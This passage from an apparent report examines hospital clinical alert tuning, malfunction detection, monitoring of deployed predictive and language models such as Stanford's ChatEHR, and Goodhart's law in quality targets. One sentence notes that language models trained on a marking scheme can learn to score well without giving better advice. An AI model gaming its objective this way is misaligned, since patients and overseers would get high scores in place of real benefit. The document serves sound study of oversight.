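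7. Discuss the proposed changes with clinical and informatics leaders.
8. Make the changes in a development copy of the record system.
9. Test them, including on unusual cases, and release them.
10. Measure the results and share them.

The fifth step comes with a warning against relying only on specialists. A radiologist may know the evidence on breast cancer screening best, but primary care doctors usually order the screening and receive the alert.

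Volunteers earned points for each stage of the work, and the top three received a "golden mouse" trophy. The organizers multiplied the points by a score based partly on the alert's burden, which they calculated as its weekly firings plus ten times its interruptive overrides. Flu vaccination alerts, for example, had 39,740 firings and 6,681 interruptive overrides, for a burden of 106,550. This steered volunteers towards the alerts that caused the most interruptions. The formula did not include how much good an alert did, so reviewers had to judge that.

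Before the program, Vanderbilt had 419 alerts that fired 488,425 times a week, and clinicians accepted 1.5% of the firings. Over two three-month rounds, 24 participants reviewed 84 alerts. They left 32 unchanged, modified 42 and turned off 10. McCoy and colleagues credit these changes with 71,227 fewer firings a week, about 15% of the total, after adjusting for changes in how often the unmodified alerts fired.

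A news article from Vanderbilt University Medical Center describes the 71,227 weekly firings removed as interruptive alerts. That can't be right, because only 42,982 of the weekly firings were interruptive before the reduction. The published total also includes messages that clinicians could ignore without clicking anything, and it doesn't separate these from the interruptive alerts.

One alert, about managing chronic illness, accounted for 40,813 of the firings removed. The other 51 changed or retired alerts accounted for 30,414, or about 6% of the original volume. A primary care doctor without builder certification identified the chronic illness alert, and informatics staff made the changes that uncertified participants proposed. The largest reduction therefore came from combining the clinical and technical skills of several people, without one person needing both.

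The leaders of Clickbusters spent about 120 hours preparing the training materials and alert data, and participants reported spending from 2 hours to 20 or more. Liu, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support*, warn that the returns from manual review diminish quickly once reviewers have made the simple improvements. In Clickbusters, the apparent decline depends on one alert. The second round removed fewer than half as many firings as the first, but without the chronic illness alert, the first round removed 8,213 firings and the second removed 22,201. A hospital's results may depend mainly on whether it still has a few very noisy alerts to find.

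### Fewer alerts and better care

Clickbusters reported how much it reduced the burden of alerts, but not whether patients received better care. The University of Rochester Medical Center measured both for a single alert. Early in the pandemic, it had introduced a pop-up prompting staff to order infection precautions for patients with possible COVID symptoms. By 2022 this was its most frequent interruptive alert, and the clinical informatics team wanted to retire it. Infection prevention staff worried that fewer patients would then have precautions in place. The two groups agreed to track the alerts and the share of symptomatic hospital patients with the correct orders.

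| Version | Alerts per week (median) | Patients with correct orders |
|---|---|---|
| Original pop-up | 8,206 | 23% |
| Added a "Not on Care Team" button | Higher | No clear change |
| Required two symptoms instead of one | Lower | 14% |
| Replaced the pop-up in hospitals with an order panel | 1,449 | 61% |

The button backfired because the alert it closed came back the next time the same person tried to open the chart. Requiring two symptoms reduced the number of alerts, but correct orders became less common. A team counting only alerts would have considered that change a success.

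The final version moved the advice into the order for a COVID test. If a doctor marked the patient as symptomatic and no precautions were in place, the software added them to the order. Alerts fell by 82% from the original level, and the pop-up remained only in outpatient clinics. On average, doctors went from ordering precautions about 20 minutes after ordering the test to ordering them about a minute before it.

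Rochester had no comparison group, and doctors' testing habits may have changed as the pandemic did. The panel also added the order automatically, so correct orders were almost certain to increase somewhat. Counting correct orders is closer to measuring what the hospital wanted than counting alerts is, but it is still a proxy for preventing infections, and Rochester did not track how many patients or staff caught COVID in its hospitals. Even so, the order data showed a problem with the second change that would not have been visible from the alert count.

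Care is harder to measure when the event an alert should prevent is rare. Children's Hospital Association's *How One Hospital Reduced EMR Alerts by 52%* (2026) describes a hospital that turned off its early warning alerts for deteriorating children because staff usually acted before the alerts appeared. The time staff spent on alerts of all kinds fell from 143 to 65 hours a month, and the hospital found no evidence that children were getting help later than before. That finding is reassuring only if the hospital looked at enough cases. For instance, if it had reviewed 60 deteriorating children and found no delays, the true rate of delay could still be as high as about 5%.

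There is also little evidence on which way of tuning works best. One of the reviews that Ray and colleagues examined covered hospitals' strategies for optimizing alerts between 2010 and 2020, and it included only eight studies.

### One nurse informaticist

Programs like Clickbusters need volunteers, which many hospitals don't have. Children's Healthcare of Atlanta gave the job to one nurse informaticist, with support from a physician informaticist and an engineer who specialized in how people use equipment. According to *A Discount Approach to Reducing Nursing Alert Burden*, she began with four alerts that made up 43% of the interruptive alerts nurses received.

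She compared each alert with the five rights, took a redesign to the people responsible for the alert and then tested it on the wards. Nurses worked through a made-up case in a test copy of the record system and described their thinking aloud. Most designs needed further changes at this stage, even though experts had already reviewed them. Many of the original alerts contained long blocks of text because the committees that requested them wanted to include everything relevant. The team rewrote them so that a nurse who read only the first few words of each line would know what to do.

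| | January–June 2022 | July–December 2022 | January–June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruptive alerts to nurses | 532,265 | 308,846 | 222,959 |
| Share acted on | 7.9% | 16.0% | Not reported |
| Estimated nursing time per month | 197 hours | 114 hours | 83 hours |

Alerts fell by 42% in the first six months after the main changes and were 58% below the original level in the next six. The paper's abstract gives the 58% figure for the first six months, which does not match the paper's counts. The time estimates are based on an assumed eight seconds per alert.

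Nurses in Atlanta saw far fewer alerts in the second period but acted on more, about 49,000 compared with about 42,000 in the first. At Johns Hopkins Bayview, by contrast, the number of cancelled orders fell. The increase in Atlanta makes it more likely that the redesign improved the remaining alerts, but it doesn't prove that the nurses' actions helped patients. The team had outcome data for only three of the alerts and no comparison group.

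The work took about 74 hours over three months, 50 of them the nurse informaticist's. If the eight-second estimate is right, nurses saved slightly more than 74 hours every month, though in scattered moments they could not necessarily use for anything else. This is good evidence that a person in a mixed role can tune alerts in little time, at least where a few alerts cause much of the trouble. The nurse informaticist knew the wards and the nursing leaders and had the authority to work on the alerts, so we can't tell which of these advantages mattered most.

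### What clinicians and committees see

Bad alerts often stay in use because the people who receive them and the people who approve them have different information. Khan and Schnipper interviewed 22 people at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston between September 2023 and March 2024 for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026). Fifteen were clinicians who received alerts. The others included pharmacists and nurses on the committees that approve alerts, two doctors who help design them and one member of the information systems team.

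The clinicians saw how alerts failed on particular patients. One described allergy warnings for drugs, such as acetaminophen, that a patient had already taken six times during the latest hospital stay. They rarely learned anything new from sepsis alerts. They would tolerate false alarms for serious dangers but wanted less urgent messages to wait until they had time.

Committee members were more aware of what could happen without an alert. They worried that patients could be harmed and that inspectors could issue citations, and one said that colleagues did not trust clinicians to do the right thing unprompted. Because a missed case can lead to an investigation, while a false alarm takes a few seconds from each of many people, it is unsurprising that committees prefer too many alerts to too few, even if the interruptions add up to a lot of time.

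The two groups also defined success differently. The information systems employee first asked whether an alert fired as intended, and called a 20% acceptance rate by clinicians the mark of "a really good BPA" (best practice advisory, Epic's name for this kind of alert). By the earlier formula, that acceptance rate could be excellent for an alert with a PPV of 20% but very poor for one with a PPV of 90%.

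Little information passed between the groups. Users could leave comments when they overrode an alert, but a clinical lead described most of the comments as angry. Another clinical lead said that the person who had requested an alert was usually absent when the team designed it. Changing an alert could take months because the proposal had to go through several committees, and the information systems employee admitted that reviews of existing alerts had fallen behind.

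An informaticist with clinical experience could explain each group's concerns to the other, but Brigham and Women's already involved practising doctors and pharmacists, and they still lacked time for maintenance and a group whose only job was to improve alerts. All the interviews came from one hospital, and few of the roughly 450 people invited took part, so the interviews can't show how common these views are.

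### Language models and other tuning software

Tuning takes so much expert time that researchers have tried to automate parts of it. In 2023, Liu and colleagues gave ChatGPT the logic of seven Vanderbilt alerts and asked it what to add or exclude. One was a real version of the warfarin warning, which alerted pharmacists when a patient had no INR result from the past seven days. Five experts in decision support then rated 36 suggestions from ChatGPT and 29 that informaticists had made during Clickbusters, without knowing which were which.

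The experts rated ChatGPT's suggestions 2.7 out of 5 for usefulness on average, compared with 3.5 for the human ones. The gap was similar when they rated whether they could accept a suggestion without editing it (1.8 against 2.8). ChatGPT produced 9 of the 20 highest-rated suggestions, including several immune-suppressing treatments missing from an alert about live vaccines, but it also named a drug that apparently doesn't exist.

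ChatGPT then ran on GPT-3.5, and current models are much more capable, so these scores are now less informative than the kinds of suggestions made. ChatGPT often contributed general medical knowledge, while some of the best human suggestions depended on knowing Vanderbilt. One informaticist, for example, pointed out that a patient's history of nausea after anesthesia might be recorded in the latest preoperative evaluation instead of the problem list. A stronger model would still need access to the hospital's records and some knowledge of how its staff use them.

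Later work has used more of that local information. In *Why do users override alerts?*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 summarize the comments clinicians leave when they override alerts. This could help with one of the slowest parts of tuning, although it captures only the views of clinicians who write comments. *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support* describes machine-learning work at Vanderbilt that looked for criteria to exclude alerts clinicians are very unlikely to accept, such as a reminder to screen a hospice patient's cholesterol.

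A more ambitious approach is to let a model decide which individual alerts to suppress. Models trained on past responses can predict which alerts clinicians will override, but those overrides include mistakes. For Rule B in the earlier example, such a model could learn to suppress the 450 correct alerts that clinicians ignored. It would score well at predicting overrides while hiding the warnings that most needed attention. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that relying on users' responses may perpetuate poor decisions. Its method instead looks for evidence in the patient's record, such as a drug the patient has taken without a reaction since the allergy was entered. That would address the acetaminophen warnings at Brigham and Women's without assuming that the doctors who dismissed them were right.

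Most of the evidence for filtering alerts with AI comes from simulations, according to *Beyond Human Error*, a 2026 paper on medication safety in intensive care. It calls for non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than an agreed margin. In such a trial, some wards could receive every alert and others only those that pass the filter, while researchers counted medication injuries in both groups. Clinicians and patients would have to agree beforehand how many extra injuries, if any, they would accept in exchange for fewer interruptions.

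## Finding alerts and models that have stopped working

Override data cover only alerts that appear on somebody's screen, so hospitals need other ways to find malfunctions such as an alert that has stopped firing. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) use "malfunction" for cases where decision support does not work as its designers intended or as people expect.

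Comparing a system with its specification can expose a malfunction but not a bad objective. If a rule should find every patient on warfarin but misses half of them, the comparison will show the fault. It would have shown nothing wrong with the algorithm that predicted medical spending, which did what its developers had built it to do. Malfunctions should therefore be easier to find than bad objectives, but some have lasted for years because nobody made the comparison.

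Missing alerts go unfixed the longest because the doctor sees only an ordinary screen, with nothing to complain about as there would be with a false alert. She would notice the gap only if she remembered that a reminder was due, so the failure stays hidden from the doctors who have forgotten and need the reminder.

### Four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital

Wright and colleagues investigated four malfunctions at the Boston hospital, which then used an outpatient record system built in-house. They estimated the number of missing or extra alerts by fitting a trend to the periods when each alert was working, allowing for weekends, and comparing the expected count with the actual one.

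| Alert | What went wrong | How long it lasted | Estimated effect | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid tests for patients on amiodarone | The drug's internal code changed, but the rule kept the old one | November 2009 to February 2013 | 9,774 alerts missing | A researcher's demonstration of the system |
| Lead tests for two-year-olds | Somebody added two blank conditions to the rule | 850 days | 176,708 alerts missing | A review of firing charts, after the alert had resumed |
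| Reminders throughout the system | A software upgrade disrupted the code that processes them | A few days | 859,182 extra alerts | Immediate complaints from users |
| Aspirin and similar drugs for coronary artery disease | An outside service stopped recognizing these drugs | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts | Complaints from users almost at once |

Amiodarone treats irregular heart rhythms but can disturb the thyroid gland, so the hospital used an alert to prompt yearly thyroid tests. When the drug's code changed from 40 to 7099, the alert still relied on the old code. Existing patients kept that code and still triggered the alert. New patients had the new code, but the alert applied only after a year on the drug, so the error had no effect at first. The number of alerts then fell gradually as new patients replaced old ones. Wright discovered the fault when the alert failed to appear for several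 test patients during a demonstration. The hospital fixed it the next day.

That discovery prompted the team to chart all 201 active alerts, and the lead test alert stood out. Finding the cause took much longer. Staff were supposed to record every edit in a separate database, but it had no entry for this alert since 2006. An automatic log contained edits, but a bug had scrambled their order. The researchers eventually had old backup tapes restored and found that somebody had added conditions on gender and smoking status without choosing any values. Both conditions were always false, so the alert could never fire. An analyst may have meant to edit a different alert. Somebody later removed the conditions, again without recording the change.

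The other two failures were easy to notice. After the upgrade, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy filled with reminders to order mammograms, Pap smears and cholesterol tests. In the coronary disease case, a restarted server began reporting that no drug was an antiplatelet, so the system advised doctors to prescribe aspirin to patients already taking it.

The two failures that produced extra alerts ended within three weeks, while the two that suppressed alerts lasted more than two years. This is what one would expect if detection depends on complaints, though four cases from one hospital are too few to establish a rule. The counts do not show how many patients missed a test, because one patient could trigger the same alert several times. The lead-testing alerts for children aged one, three and four also kept working, and may have caught some of the children the broken alert missed.

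These investigations relied more on technical access than on clinical training. Wright has a PhD and is not a physician. The team needed the source code, the logs and the tapes, and without them a doctor who suspected that the lead alert had disappeared could not have found out why.

To see whether other hospitals had similar problems, the researchers emailed a survey to a mailing list for chief medical information officers and received 29 replies. Twenty-seven respondents reported at least one malfunction, and 19 had them at least once a year. Users had reported malfunctions at 24 of the sites, whereas only 9 sites had found any through ongoing testing and 6 through performance reports. Two respondents were very confident that their procedures would stop every malfunction before it reached users, and none was totally confident. The survey shows that the Boston hospital was not unusual in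 having malfunctions, but it can't show how common they are nationally, because people who had seen them may have been more likely to reply.

### What breaks

In *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018) collected 68 malfunctions from 14 sites and sorted them by cause. They found the cases through interviews, an online survey, records of when alerts fired, and comments users left when overriding alerts.

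| Cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Error in building the rule | 14 | An analyst enters a minimum age of 10 instead of 16 |
| Error in conceiving the rule | 11 | An expert listing the heparins leaves out a whole group of them |
| New code or term | 10 | A new brand of a drug is missing from the rule |
| Defect in the record software | 10 | An import tool scrambles diagnosis codes |
| Move between computer environments | 7 | An unfinished rule goes live by accident |
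| New kind of value | 6 | Weights change from pounds to kilograms |
| Failure of an outside service | 4 | A drug classification service returns wrong answers |
| Text that doesn't match the logic | 3 | An alert cites a diagnosis that is not on the patient's problem list |
| Rule wrongly switched on or off | 2 | Nobody activates the flu vaccine reminder while the person responsible is on leave |
| Shared component changed | 1 | Editing a code list for one rule breaks another |

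Errors in conceiving a rule are similar to bad objectives. The heparin rule followed its written specification, but the expert would recognize the omission as a mistake once someone pointed it out. If the objective were bad, the designers might defend the same output.

In 37 of the cases, the rule had been wrong since it went live. Hospitals usually build a rule in one copy of the record system, test it in a second and then move it to the live one, where the codes and settings may differ. Some of the organizations prohibited testing in the live system, so they could not directly check whether a rule still worked after the move.

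Users reported 37 of the 68 malfunctions. Rules fired when they shouldn't have in 33 cases and failed to fire in 18, but the second figure is probably too low because users seldom report missing alerts. At one hospital, an interface fault blocked all advice on imaging orders for four days. Automated monitoring detected the fault, but nobody complained, even though alerts had fallen from more than 1,000 a day to zero.

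### Charts, test patients and comments

The simplest monitoring tool is a chart of how often each alert fires. A control chart adds limits that the count should rarely cross by chance. For events that occur independently at a steady rate, the standard deviation of the count is the square root of its average. An alert that averages 100 firings a week would have a standard deviation of 10, so limits three standard deviations from the average would be 70 and 130. Extra tests can detect smaller but persistent changes, for example by flagging eight weeks in a row on the same side of the average.

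Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, looked for malfunctions in five years of data for 226 alerts at Oregon Health & Science University. An expert looking at charts of the data picked out 21 suspicious patterns. Four were malfunctions, eight had innocent explanations and nine remained unexplained. Neither users nor analysts had noticed any of the four malfunctions. One alert was meant to ensure that a blood cancer clinic recorded patients' heights, which staff need to calculate chemotherapy doses. It had stopped because its rule referred to a department that was no longer active in the record system.

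Control charts were suitable for 154 of the alerts and flagged 62 of them, including 18 of the 19 that the expert had found suspicious. If the expert's judgment is taken as correct, the sensitivity is 95% and the positive predictive value is 29%. At most four of the 62 flagged alerts (about 6%) had a confirmed malfunction, though some of the unexplained cases may also have been malfunctions. Someone still has to investigate each flagged alert. Clinical knowledge saves time, since a flu alert should fire much less in summer and a drug alert may fire much more when doctors change their practice.

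Slow failures like the amiodarone one are harder for these charts to catch. If an alert that should fire 100 times a week falls to 90, most weeks will still be within the limits. A cumulative sum chart (CUSUM) adds up the shortfalls instead:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + expected count − actual count − k)

Here k is an allowance for ordinary variation. With k set at 5, a shortfall of 10 a week adds 5 to the total each week, so the total reaches an alarm level of 50 after ten weeks. Other methods estimate when the average changed. Ray, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) compared six statistical models, including one of this kind, in *Using statistical anomaly detection models to find clinical decision support malfunctions*.

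A chart of alert counts over time can't reveal a rule that never worked, because its count never changes. Hospitals can find such rules with test patients, which are made-up records with a known correct result. For the amiodarone rule, one test patient might have 13 months on the drug and no thyroid test, which should trigger the alert, and another might have a recent test, which should not. Wright, Hickman and colleagues recommend rerunning these tests for both old and new rules after every upgrade or edit. The test records also need updating, because a test patient created before November 2009 would still have had the old amiodarone code, and the test would have passed while real patients were missing their alerts.

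User comments are a third source. *Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and Ray, 2019) studied whether the reasons clinicians type when they override an alert could reveal malfunctions. One alert recommended monitoring blood levels of cyclosporine, which prevents rejection of transplanted organs. It also fired for patients using the drug as eye drops, very little of which reaches the blood. "Cyclosporine is eye drops!" one user wrote. Unlike a chart, comments like this give the cause of a malfunction as well as the symptom.

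The same confusion can also stop an alert from firing, and then nobody sees it to comment on it. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, describe nine malfunctions in which a rule mishandled the way patients take a drug. At several hospitals, alerts recommending beta-blockers for heart patients failed to fire for anyone using timolol, a beta-blocker in eye drops for glaucoma. Another alert, which suggested treatment for smokers not yet receiving any, skipped those using a nasal spray for dry eyes because the spray has the same ingredient as a tablet that helps people quit. One of the researchers saw a Facebook ad for the spray and checked his hospital's code lists. He needed to know both what the drug was for and how the lists worked, so this is a better example of the value of mixed skills than the Boston investigations.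 A routine search would be more reliable than luck, and the researchers suggest looking for lists that contain both a form of a drug that acts throughout the body and a form that acts locally.

### Screening 1,500 alerts at Mayo Clinic

Hospitals have too many alerts to investigate each one this closely. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) used six months of data from 2023 to screen about 1,500 interruptive alerts at Mayo Clinic. The team included a physician and a nurse trained in informatics, an informatics fellow and two technical analysts. They ranked alerts by number of overrides, looked for sudden changes, and took the results to an existing panel of more than thirty clinical and technical experts.

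Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Eight had been stable over the six months, and clinicians overrode them about 95% of the time, compared with 75% for the remaining alerts. Some had design problems. For example, an alert prompting doctors to verify a patient's home medications fired if they opened that part of the record before the pharmacist had finished. Others existed to satisfy regulators, which limited what the team could change.

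The other three alerts had risen sharply. One, which warned that a patient's isolation precautions did not match an infection, jumped in April 2023 and eventually accounted for almost 10% of overrides. The panel did not recognize the alert, and technical staff found no error in its logic and no recent edits. Clinical staff explained in interviews that Mayo had just ended universal masking, and that the alert was interrupting bedside nurses who considered infection surveillance somebody else's job. The team recommended sending the alert silently to infection control staff instead. They did not report how many alerts remained afterwards or whether more patients got the right precautions.

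Al Wahsh and colleagues define a malfunction more broadly, as any undesired output during clinical work. By the narrower definition, the isolation alert was probably working as built, but the conditions around it had changed. Al Wahsh and colleagues also began their screening with overridden alerts, so they could not have found the amiodarone or lead failures. A hospital would need to track falling alert counts as well as rising overrides.

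### Models that keep producing scores

A rule that loses an input often stops producing alerts, but a predictive model may keep producing plausible scores. Suppose a laboratory switches its lactate results from millimoles per liter to milligrams per deciliter. A normal result of 1 becomes 9, and a model built for the old unit will rate healthy patients as severely ill. If the result disappears, the software may substitute an average value and underestimate the risk of the sickest patients.

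Models can also become less accurate while the data feed is working correctly, a problem developers call drift. In covariate drift, the mix of patients changes, for instance because a hospital opens a trauma unit and admits more young people. In concept drift, the relationship between the inputs and the outcome changes, as when a new treatment makes the same test results less dangerous. Developers can detect covariate drift from the inputs alone, and it may do no harm, but to detect concept drift they need to know what happened to the patients.

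*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* illustrates how to watch for both, using a simulated model that predicts blood pressure 15 minutes ahead. Two CUSUM charts track the model's inputs, heart rate and current blood pressure, and a third tracks the gap between predicted and actual values. The third chart can reveal problems quickly because the actual blood pressure is known 15 minutes after each prediction. For a model that predicts death within six months, the same chart would lag by at least six months. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) says that reliable outcomes often arrive late or not at all. It also warns that retraining a model too often can destabilize it, while retraining too rarely lets its performance decline.

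Hospitals can have clinicians review a sample of cases, but small samples reveal only large changes. If an alert's true PPV is 27%, a review of 100 alerts will usually give a figure between 18% and 36%, so a fall to 20% could easily go unnoticed. Reviewing 400 alerts would halve that range but take four times as much of clinicians' time. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes separate statistical tests for changes in the data and changes in performance, designed to need as few reviewed cases as possible.

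A successful alert can also make its model look worse. In the earlier ward example, the model flagged 40 of the 50 patients who were going to deteriorate, along with 110 others. Suppose nurses respond to the alerts and prevent half of those 40 patients from deteriorating.

| | Before anyone acts on the alerts | After nurses respond |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 | 20 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 10 | 10 |
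| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| PPV | 27% | 13% |

The model has not changed, and 20 patients are better off, but on a performance chart the model would appear to have failed. Retraining it on the new records would teach it that patients like those 20 are at low risk. The sepsis alerts discussed earlier can have the opposite effect, making a model look more accurate than it is, because they prompt the cultures and antibiotics that count as evidence of sepsis. To find out whether a model has failed or its alerts are preventing harm, a hospital could withhold alerts for a random group of patients, but it would then be denying them a warning it believes is useful. Recording what staff did after each alert is less conclusive but easier to justify.

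### Hospitals that monitor deployed models

Routine monitoring is recent and still patchy. In *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, a chief medical informatics officer says that "about five years ago, we weren't monitoring anything." The officer's hospital began by checking models once a year, and most institutions in the study still used ad hoc methods. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

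Even a basic check can find a problem. The University of Pennsylvania's health system uses a model to predict cancer patients' risk of death and prompt doctors to discuss end-of-life wishes with them. A routine check found that the model's performance had decayed, according to Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run*. An expert quoted in the original version of the article, KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money*, believed several other hospital algorithms had also weakened during the pandemic.

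Some newer tools flag possible problems before outcomes are known. A 2026 policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, describes one that estimates the uncertainty in a radiology model's reading of each scan for a brain bleed, so that a radiologist can check the doubtful ones more closely. Vanderbilt University has focused on getting information to the right people. Its *Human-centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system* (2025) describes dashboards and a page for each model, designed for teams across the health system.

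*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes Stanford Health Care's monitoring scheme, one of the most detailed published. The scheme covers system integrity (whether the software runs properly), performance (whether its output is accurate) and impact (whether it helps clinicians and patients). For each measure, a monitoring plan specifies when to review it, who must act if it changes and what that person should do. This addresses one weakness of the Boston hospital's arrangements, where users often knew about malfunctions but developers and safety leaders mostly did not.

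*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) applies the scheme to ChatEHR, Stanford's system for using language models with patient records. ChatEHR has seven automations, each of which runs a fixed prompt for a set task, such as checking whether patients are eligible for transfer. It also has a chat interface where clinicians can ask anything.

| | Automations | Chat interface |
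|---|---|---|
| System integrity | Records processed, errors, timeouts, and whether the data retrieved still match the original test data | Response times, errors, timeouts and number of users |
| Performance | Score on test cases and clinicians' agreement with the output | Common tasks, user-reported errors and unsupported claims in summaries |
| Impact | Follow-up of flagged patients, time saved and running cost | Clinical or operational benefit and running cost |

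Test cases for an automation serve the same purpose as test patients for a rule. Each contains a patient's record, the prompt and an answer approved by clinicians. Stanford reruns them whenever a vendor updates or retires the underlying model, since a new version may respond differently to the same prompt. It also retrieves some of the test patients' records again and compares them with the originals, which could expose a failure like the changed amiodarone code. Clinicians' corrections become new test cases.

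The chat interface has no fixed task to test, and Shah and colleagues found benchmarks insufficient for monitoring it. They instead broke summaries into individual claims and checked each against the patient's record. The average summary contained 0.73 hallucinations (statements with no support in the record) and 1.60 inaccuracies (statements that contradicted it). Stanford can use these rates as a baseline to detect whether summaries later get worse, but they count a slightly wrong date the same as a wrong drug dose. Clinicians would have to grade the errors by severity before the hospital could tell whether a new model that made fewer errors was also safer.

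Checking every use this way would be expensive. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) proposes monitoring shared capabilities centrally, instead of treating each application as a separate model. A decline in the quality of summaries, for example, could affect several tools at once. The paper also recommends that staff regularly practise important tasks without AI, which would help them keep the skills they need to recognize a bad answer.

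Usage figures are much easier to collect but can't replace these checks. Duke's health system has a similar tool, Scout, which answers questions about a patient's record and links each claim to its source. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) examined who used Scout, how often and for what, but did not retest its accuracy or measure clinical outcomes. Clinicians can follow Scout's links to check what an answer includes, but the links don't reveal omissions, such as a missing allergy, which are as easy to miss as an alert that never fired.

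## When a system meets its objective and harms patients

Monitoring for malfunctions is unlikely to detect harmful optimization, in which a system does what its designers intended but harms patients because the objective was wrong or incomplete.

Prictor (2022), in *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, draws a similar legal distinction between decision support that gives wrong advice and decision support that works as it should but still leads clinicians into mistakes, for instance by showing so many alerts that they overlook a dangerous one. Under Australian law, which she analyzes, it would be hard to hold a developer liable for harm from software that works properly, partly because it is difficult to prove that the software caused the harm. Developers may therefore have little legal reason to look for this kind of harm.

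One common cause is that a measure stops measuring well once people use it as a target, which is known as Goodhart's law. *Accountability Measures* (Chassin, Loeb and colleagues, 2010) gives an example from American hospitals, which had to report how many heart failure patients received full instructions before going home. Thorough teaching at discharge keeps patients out of the hospital, but the measure recorded only whether somebody had documented it. A hospital could raise its score by designing a better form, and researchers found no relationship between hospitals' scores and their readmission rates. Language models trained on a written marking scheme can likewise learn to score well without giving better advice.

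Some targets are good proxies for patient benefit. A beta-blocker prescription after a heart attack is much closer to the benefit than a ticked box is, and harder to fake. The share of heart attack patients who left the hospital with one rose from 87.3% in 2002 to 98.3% in 2009. Chassin and colleagues could not tell how much of that rise came from measurement, because nearly every hospital took part in it.

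An objective can also harm patients in ways Goodhart's law doesn't cover. Whoever set it may have wanted something other than patients' health, or it may work on average but fail one group, as the algorithm that predicted medical spending failed Black patients.

### An alert that blocked the order

Clinicians override most alerts, so hospitals sometimes use a hard stop, which blocks the order outright. Strom and colleagues tested a "nearly hard stop" in a randomized trial at two academic medical centers in Philadelphia between August 2006 and February 2007. The stop blocked almost all orders for trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic, in patients taking warfarin, because the antibiotic strengthens warfarin's effect and can cause serious bleeding. The trial assigned 1,981 doctors and nurse practitioners to either the nearly hard stop or standard practice.

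The trial counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Penn Medicine reports that this happened after 57.2% of alerts in the hard-stop group and 13.5% in the other group. But after six months, the university's institutional review board, which protects research participants, ended the trial. Four patients in the hard-stop group had not received one of the two drugs when they needed it. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports that the delays lasted up to three days and that the researchers' own monitoring found them.

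The objective was incomplete because some patients need both drugs. Someone with an artificial heart valve may develop *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection for which this antibiotic is the usual first choice. Doctors can give the two together if they check the INR often and adjust the warfarin. The measure of success could not be used to distinguish such a patient from one whose doctor had made a mistake, so giving up on a necessary drug would have counted as a desired response.

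Accounts differ on how serious the delays were. Penn Medicine reports that none of the four patients came to harm, while *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, calls the delays clinically important and says the patients needed immediate treatment. Both could be true, since a patient can go without an urgent drug for three days and, by chance, avoid harm.

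The trial also doesn't settle whether the block did more harm than good. The two groups had 342 alerts in total, so the four delays in the hard-stop group followed more than 1% of that group's alerts. Per 100 alerts, the block prevented about 44 more reorders than standard practice did. If a serious bleed is about as bad as a delay in needed treatment, the block could have done more good than harm only if more than one in 37 of those reorders would have caused a serious bleed. A count of orders can't show whether that many would have.

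A list of exceptions would have helped, but its writer would have had to think of every legitimate reason in advance. A doctor with an unusual reason can override an ordinary alert, but with a hard stop she has to find somebody who can release the order while the patient waits. Prictor suggests that if a system forced clinicians to follow its advice, a patient would find it easier to argue that the developer owed him a duty of care.

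Results like this are unusual in the published literature. Alerts improved prescribing in almost all of the 69 studies in the review, and they improved patient outcomes in most of the studies that reported them. The review mentions one other clear exception, in which surgical infections rose after a hospital introduced an alert to shorten preventive antibiotic courses around heart surgery. However, some studies did not measure patient outcomes, and a study that measured only prescribing would have counted the Philadelphia alert as a success.

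### The four-hour target for antibiotics

In 2004, Medicare and the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, began measuring how many patients with pneumonia received antibiotics within four hours of arrival. The earlier goal had been eight hours. This was a reporting rule, not software, but hospitals were in a similar position to a model in training, because they had a number to raise and no penalty for anything it didn't measure.

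The target had a sensible purpose. In *CMS metric may prompt excessive antibiotic use* (O'Reilly, 2008), Mark Metersky, a lung specialist on Medicare's expert panel, recalled patients waiting six, eight or ten hours for a first dose of antibiotics and dying from the delay. Large studies of past records had found fewer deaths among elderly patients treated within four hours, although nobody had run a randomized trial.

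Those studies looked back at patients already known to have pneumonia, but in the emergency department a doctor has to decide how to treat a coughing patient before knowing the diagnosis. Wachter et al. later warned against extrapolating from patients with known diagnoses to patients without one, and recommended that the people who will have to work under a quality measure help develop it. Medicare already had medical experts on its panel, but Wachter et al. wanted advice from clinicians who faced the decision under the conditions in which the target would apply.

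Suppose 100 people arrive with a cough and shortness of breath, and 30 of them have pneumonia. If doctors wait for an X-ray before giving antibiotics, they might treat 21 of the 30 within four hours and no one without pneumonia, for a score of 70%. If they give everyone antibiotics at the door, the score is 100%, but 70 people take a drug they don't need. Those 70 don't affect the score because it counts only patients who leave the hospital with a diagnosis of pneumonia.

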